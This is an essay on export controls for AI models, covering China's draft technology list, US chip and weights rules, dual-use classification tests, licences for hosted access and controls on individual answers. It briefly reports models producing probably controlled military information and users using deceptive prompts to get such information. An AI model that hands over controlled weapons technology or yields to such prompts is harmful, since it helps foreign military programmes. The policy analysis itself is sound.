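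The list also covers technology used in ordinary work. Colville notes that it includes some voice-recognition systems and translation systems for languages spoken in China. A government that worries about foreign intelligence services can have reasons to list translation, even though few people would call it a dangerous capability.

### The same model by a different route

The Chinese draft distinguishes between ways of transferring a model, according to commerce ministry answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers would count as an export. A developer that installed the model on its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence. Foreign customers could use the same model through an app, a website or a programming interface without a technology-export licence.

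Beijing would thus control weights but not hosted access. This is close to what supporters of controlled access want, except that the draft would not require suppliers to check customers' identities or block dangerous requests. When the ministry answered a question about online use, it addressed restricted models but did not explain how the ban on malicious-code technology would apply to online use.

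Open-weight releases would get automatic licences too, and technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls. In July, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), officials had discussed a stricter option, which would limit foreign downloads of the best models' weights but leave online access open. Colville thinks the main question is whether automatic licences will be extra paperwork or a new way to control open releases.

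Early signs suggest that the control amounts to paperwork. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, before any licence requirement takes effect. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports, citing a state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and completed open releases and foreign licensing by 22 October. Two companies in one week is little evidence, and the government could still take longer over a model it wanted to keep in the country.

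Registration also applies when a foreign owner takes control of the technology. ChinaTalk connects this with Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review, and the new system would give them export-control grounds for stopping a similar deal. An acquisition can transfer engineers' know-how even if nobody sends the model weights.

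### Specially designed, or required

Most dual-use controls start from a physical item, such as a missile or a radar, and also cover software "specially designed or modified" for it. They cover technology, meaning technical information such as blueprints and formulae, if that information is "required" for the item to reach the performance that put it on the control list. SIPRI suggests that exporters classifying a model could look for evidence on both tests at each stage of its development.

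General machine-learning methods would usually fail the second test because they help with almost everything. Training data can show more about a model's purpose. If a developer collected radar signals, labelled them by aircraft type and trained a model to recognise them, those choices would be good evidence that the model was meant for air defence. Training a model on a large part of the internet provides no such evidence.

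The software test depends mostly on purpose, but a model may gain dangerous skills that nobody intended. If Anthropic is right that Mythos Preview's hacking skills arose unintentionally, the most capable hacking model of its time might not have counted as software specially designed for hacking, while a much weaker program written to attack one kind of router would. The test works better if dangerous skills require specialized training, because an official could look for that training in the records.

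The "required" test is also hard to apply to general-purpose models. Suppose a model helps engineers improve a radar's range by 10%. They might have managed the same improvement with another model, a textbook or more time, so it is hard to show that this model was required. If officials relaxed the test to cover anything that helps, it would also cover ordinary tools such as spreadsheets. SIPRI warns that controls on every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

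Catch-all controls avoid the classification problem by applying to any software intended for a weapon of mass destruction, or for military use in a state under a United Nations arms embargo. They help when an exporter knows that its customer is a weapons laboratory, but much less when the customer has an honest civil purpose and a colleague in another ministry later finds a military use for the software.

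SIPRI recommends clearer guidance on both tests, and new list entries for specific sensitive technologies such as facial recognition. That would probably work for specialised systems, but for a general-purpose model someone would still have to choose which of its thousands of possible uses belong on the list.

### Foreign users and individual answers

A government can also license the use of a hosted model. The US order of June 2026 did this by nationality, and the exemption that followed did it by organisation. In principle, a licence could be much more specific, naming a foreign agency, the staff who may log in, the tasks they may set and the records the supplier must keep. This requires only that the supplier can separate permitted requests from forbidden ones, even if the model itself has both useful and dangerous capabilities. It fails if the user lies or copies enough answers to train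 another model.

Controls on outputs go further and treat each answer a model gives as a possible export. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that American law already allows this. The rules on military and dual-use technology control technical information according to its content, so a design for a missile guidance system is controlled whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it.

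The Law Reform Institute, a research organisation, tested whether models can produce such material. Working with an expert in the US arms-export rules, it put straightforward questions to models from four leading American developers, without trying to get round the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of military equipment. Nobody built anything from the answers, so some may have been wrong.

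The law generally exempts information that is already public, and a developer might argue that its model only repeats such information. Just Security doubts that this argument always works, because a model can combine scattered public facts into a design that nobody has published. The exemption in the arms rules also covers only particular ways of publishing, and a private answer to one user is not a publication just because anyone could have asked the question.

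According to Just Security, the exporter is most likely the company that runs the model, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to add. Civil penalties do not depend on intent, so a company could be liable even if a foreign user used deceptive prompts to obtain controlled information. Companies therefore have a strong reason to block anything doubtful, but a block on every subject on the control lists would cover much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and computing.

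Judging answers one at a time isn't practical for a public service. How the law treats an answer can depend on its subject and on the recipient's nationality and location, and an expert may need hours to classify it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a service gets 10 million requests a day and a filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers, leaving about 100,000 to review. At two hours each, the company would need 25,000 experts working eight-hour days. If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.1%, the company would still need 2,500.

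Just Security therefore recommends that officials set strict expectations only for the most sensitive subjects and consider what foreign models can already provide. This is more realistic, but it would leave most answers uncontrolled, including the millions of ordinary programming answers that a rival might use for distillation.

### A health ministry's request

Suppose the health ministry of a neutral state wants to use a leading model to maintain the software that holds hospital records, which includes finding and fixing security flaws. It also wants to use the model for drug research, including gene therapy. Because the records are confidential, the ministry would like to run the model on 100 H100s of its own. The state also has an intelligence service, which has not requested the model.

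The ministry's order comes to about 1.6 million TPP under the American chip rule, well below the 12 million limit, and the ministry has no plans to rent computing power to Chinese companies. If no other US restriction applies to the country, the exporter can ship the chips. If the country is Thailand, the exporter needs a licence even for 100 chips, and officials will consider how well Thailand enforces export controls. The rule does not depend on which model the ministry runs in either case. The ministry could load GLM-5.3, and the intelligence service could use the machines at night.

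A weights control like the AI Diffusion Rule would require a licence if the ministry chose a closed American model above the threshold. The licensing officer could only approve the export of the whole model, including whatever hacking and biological skills it has, or refuse it. The ministry could download an open-weight model without a licence. Now that the rule is gone, whether the ministry can get an American company's closed weights probably depends mainly on whether the company agrees to provide them.

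If the ministry asked a Chinese developer instead, the draft controls would let the ministry use even a restricted model online, but installing that model on the ministry's machines would need a licence. The developer could get an automatic licence to publish the weights, and the ministry could then download them. A separate tool for finding flaws in hospital software might also need a licence, but the ban on malicious code should not affect ordinary repairs.

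The draft treats drug research in similar detail. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) explains that the draft would ban exports of technology for certain genetic modifications of pathogens, and for growing pathogens in ways meant to give them new abilities. The bans on transferring whole drug platforms would not cover technology for developing, testing and making a specific drug. Exporters would need a licence for methods of discovering certain new gene-therapy targets, which they could get automatically in a public-health emergency. These entries separate dangerous from useful biology quite carefully, but they describe technologies for laboratories and drug companies. They do not settle whether a general-purpose model that could explain the banned pathogen work would be covered.

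Officials would probably approve the request under the older legal tests, because the model was not specially designed for a weapon, the ministry has no weapons purpose, and the exporter has no reason to suspect one. The tests would not cover any later use by the intelligence service, since officials judge the application on what the exporter knows at the time.

A licence for hosted access would let the ministry get its software repairs without receiving the weights. The supplier could admit only named staff, block exploits and notice if someone started searching a foreign army's software for flaws. The ministry would have to send its code abroad, though it could keep the patient records at home. Some of its gene-therapy work might go to a weaker model, as happened to most biology requests sent to Fable 5. If relations between the supplier's government and the ministry's later broke down,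 the service could stop.

Controls on outputs would rarely interfere with the repairs, since a patch for a hospital database is unlikely to contain controlled technology. The biology would be harder, and the ministry's staff would complicate it, because a licence that covers the country's citizens may not cover a Russian chemist in the same laboratory. But one ministry is much easier to supervise than the public. If it sends 5,000 requests a day and the filter flags 1% of them, the supplier has to review 50 answers a day, which would take about 13 experts if each answer takes two hours. A rich customer might pay for that, but a poor country's health ministry probably couldn't.

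### Which view of separability each control fits

Officials often combine these controls. For each control, the table gives the position that would best justify using it alone and something that would weaken the case for it.

| What needs a licence | Position that would justify it | What would weaken the case |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing power | Bundling argument, or concern about a rival's overall power | Models that need much less computing power |
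| Weights above a threshold | Bundling argument | A reliable way to remove dangerous skills, or comparable open weights |
| Named capabilities | Dangerous skills can be left out | Cheap restoration by fine-tuning |
| Foreign users' access | Access can be controlled instead | False accounts, distillation or stolen weights |
| Individual answers | Access can be controlled instead | Harmless-looking answers that add up to a dangerous one |

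People who think withholding gains little would mostly want exemptions. American law already lets officials relax a control when buyers can get a comparable item from a foreign source. Just Security points out that they do so item by item, which is awkward for a foreign model that can produce controlled information on many subjects. A sceptic might still want to exempt any closed model no more capable than the best open-weight one. The limit would rise as better open-weight models came out, and officials would have to decide whether to compare the models' general ability or their skill at the most dangerous tasks.

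Jeffrey Ding's argument about national power would instead support limits on computing power or on ordinary commercial use. A government that accepted it would have to treat the health ministry's hospital software as a concern, at least if the ministry belonged to a rival state.

Capability removal has the least legal support so far. It would need a rule that let developers export a model more freely after showing that it lacked a dangerous skill, preferably in tests by outsiders who had the weights, a search tool and time to fine-tune. China's draft gives developers some reason to reduce hacking ability, and Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba released models with less of it within weeks. But because of the draft's size threshold, a developer that removed all hacking skill from a model with 2 trillion parameters would still need a licence to install it at a foreign hospital. The developer could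 get a licence automatically by publishing the weights.
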